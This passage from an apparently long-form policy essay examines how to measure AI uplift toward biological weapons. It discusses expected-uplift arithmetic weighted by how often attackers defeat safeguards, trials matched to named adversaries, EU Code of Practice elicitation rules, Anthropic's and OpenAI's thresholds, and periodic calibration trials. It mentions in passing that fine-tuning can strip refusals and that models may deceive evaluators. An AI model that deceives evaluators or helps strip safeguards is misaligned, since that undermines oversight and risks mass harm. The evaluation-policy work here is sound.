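If *D* is 2 percentage points, *H* is 40 points and *f* is 5%, the average is 3.9 points. Slightly more than half of it comes from the one attacker in 20 who defeats the safeguards. A developer would report 2 points if it tested only the deployed product, and 40 if it tested only the helpful-only model. The formula leaves out partial failures, and nobody has a good estimate of *f*.

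### Matching each test to a named adversary

Another alternative is to choose a specific adversary and give participants what that adversary would have. Testers then know when to stop adding resources. A worst-case tester could always add another specialist, another month or more computing power, but none of these belongs in a test about a novice with a laptop. The result is also easier to use, because developers often define their danger thresholds in terms of particular kinds of people, such as those with an undergraduate science degree.

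It is difficult to choose which adversary to test for, and a test designed around the wrong one could be realistic and still miss the main danger. Even the suspicious cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 don't settle the choice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't show that anyone would use the models' abilities to develop a real weapon.

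Each adversary also needs a separate trial, and trials of expert teams are especially hard to run. Righetti notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when a team designs something new than when it follows an established procedure. The work also needs stricter oversight. He thinks researchers should start piloting such trials now.

Matched and worst-case tests overlap, because a test matched to an adversary who has an altered open-weight model would use a model with almost no working safeguards. The most sensible approach seems to be to choose participants and a time limit that fit the adversary, then provide the least restricted model that the adversary could plausibly get. Under this rule, a trial of novices might use an altered open-weight model, while a trial of a well-funded team would use a helpful-only frontier model.

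### What the EU and developers require

In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), with a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an online guide, adds that developers may show compliance in other ways. The underlying legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later.

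The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rules on elicitation in Appendix 3.2 of the code. Developers that sign the code must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way developers expect people to use it. Example methods include changing the model's computing budget, giving it tools, improving its prompts and fine-tuning it (training it further).

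The code therefore combines worst-case testing with matching. The words "at least" suggest that state-of-the-art elicitation is a minimum, and that developers must exceed it if a likely adversary could do better. A novice is unlikely to reach even that minimum, so for novices the code calls for stronger elicitation than the adversary could manage. Fine-tuning can remove refusals and so could produce something close to a helpful-only model, but it is only one of the code's examples of elicitation.

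Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and is less specific about elicitation than the 2024 version, which required testers to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". That phrase now appears only in the changelog. Anthropic says it can't give highly specific details in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it commits to publishing its evidence and reasoning in regular risk reports.

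Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain a weapon and use it. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having this ability. On 26 May 2026, it changed the threshold for novel weapons from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier.

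The footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model, this team would have to be able to do work that would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the best available AI models dated from 2023.

This wording calls for a different kind of trial. Researchers could test the old threshold by comparing teams with and without the model, but to test the new one directly, they would have to compare a team that has the model with a team that has a world-leading specialist, who would be very hard to recruit. The specialist's team also couldn't use any AI newer than 2023. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise partly resembles this trial because it compared specialists with generalists, but both groups had the model.

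Anthropic says it changed the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". The company calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' record of it, *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version is narrower because it considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, not other ways it might help. He is right that the standard for the model's ability is now higher.

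The new wording may be broader in one respect, though. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) described novel weapons that could cause damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new threshold includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19.

OpenAI also defines its main threshold in terms of an adversary. *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document for that product, defines a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI applied that level's safeguards as a precaution, treating an underestimate of the model's capability as a worse mistake than an overestimate.

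OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, treats safeguards separately from the model's ability. OpenAI promises to set out "how we'll confirm internally and show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the general direction but describes it as "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Without a stated standard, a company could test its deployed product carefully and still have no agreed way to decide whether it had passed.

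### Regular trials to check the benchmarks

The argument so far assumes that a trial run under the right conditions would be roughly accurate, but Righetti cautions that researchers don't yet know whether uplift trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Ho and Berg list reasons for both. A trial may overestimate uplift if its task is too simple or if it provides a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to assemble. It may underestimate uplift if it is much shorter than a real attempt or if its participants are less determined than an attacker.

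Righetti is more concerned about underestimation. He still thinks the laboratory trial showed that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But he argues that trials which might underestimate the risk can't be the only basis for judging it.

He proposes running in-depth trials about every six months, separately from the testing that companies do before each release. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is too short for a long trial. They would still use benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how much they could learn about uplift from those scores.

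Suppose one trial finds an uplift of 2 percentage points for models that score 0.45 on a benchmark, and the next finds 8 points for models that score 0.60. A developer whose new model scores 0.55 could then guess that its uplift is around 6 points. If a later trial found only 1 point for models that scored 0.70, developers would know not to rely on that benchmark.

The proposal would take time to work. Two trials a year would provide only a few comparisons, and trials the size of the 2025 one would leave each estimate very uncertain. Models may also reach the top of a benchmark before researchers learn what its scores mean. Righetti suggests testing several models in each trial, since most of the costs are fixed. But dividing 153 people into three groups instead of two would leave 51 in each, so researchers would need more people to keep the same precision.

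Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He doesn't think that risk is acceptable when the possible harm is too great or the next trial is too far away. When evidence is needed constantly, he suggests a continuous trial that new participants join as new models come out. A developer planning an open-weight release would need the results beforehand.
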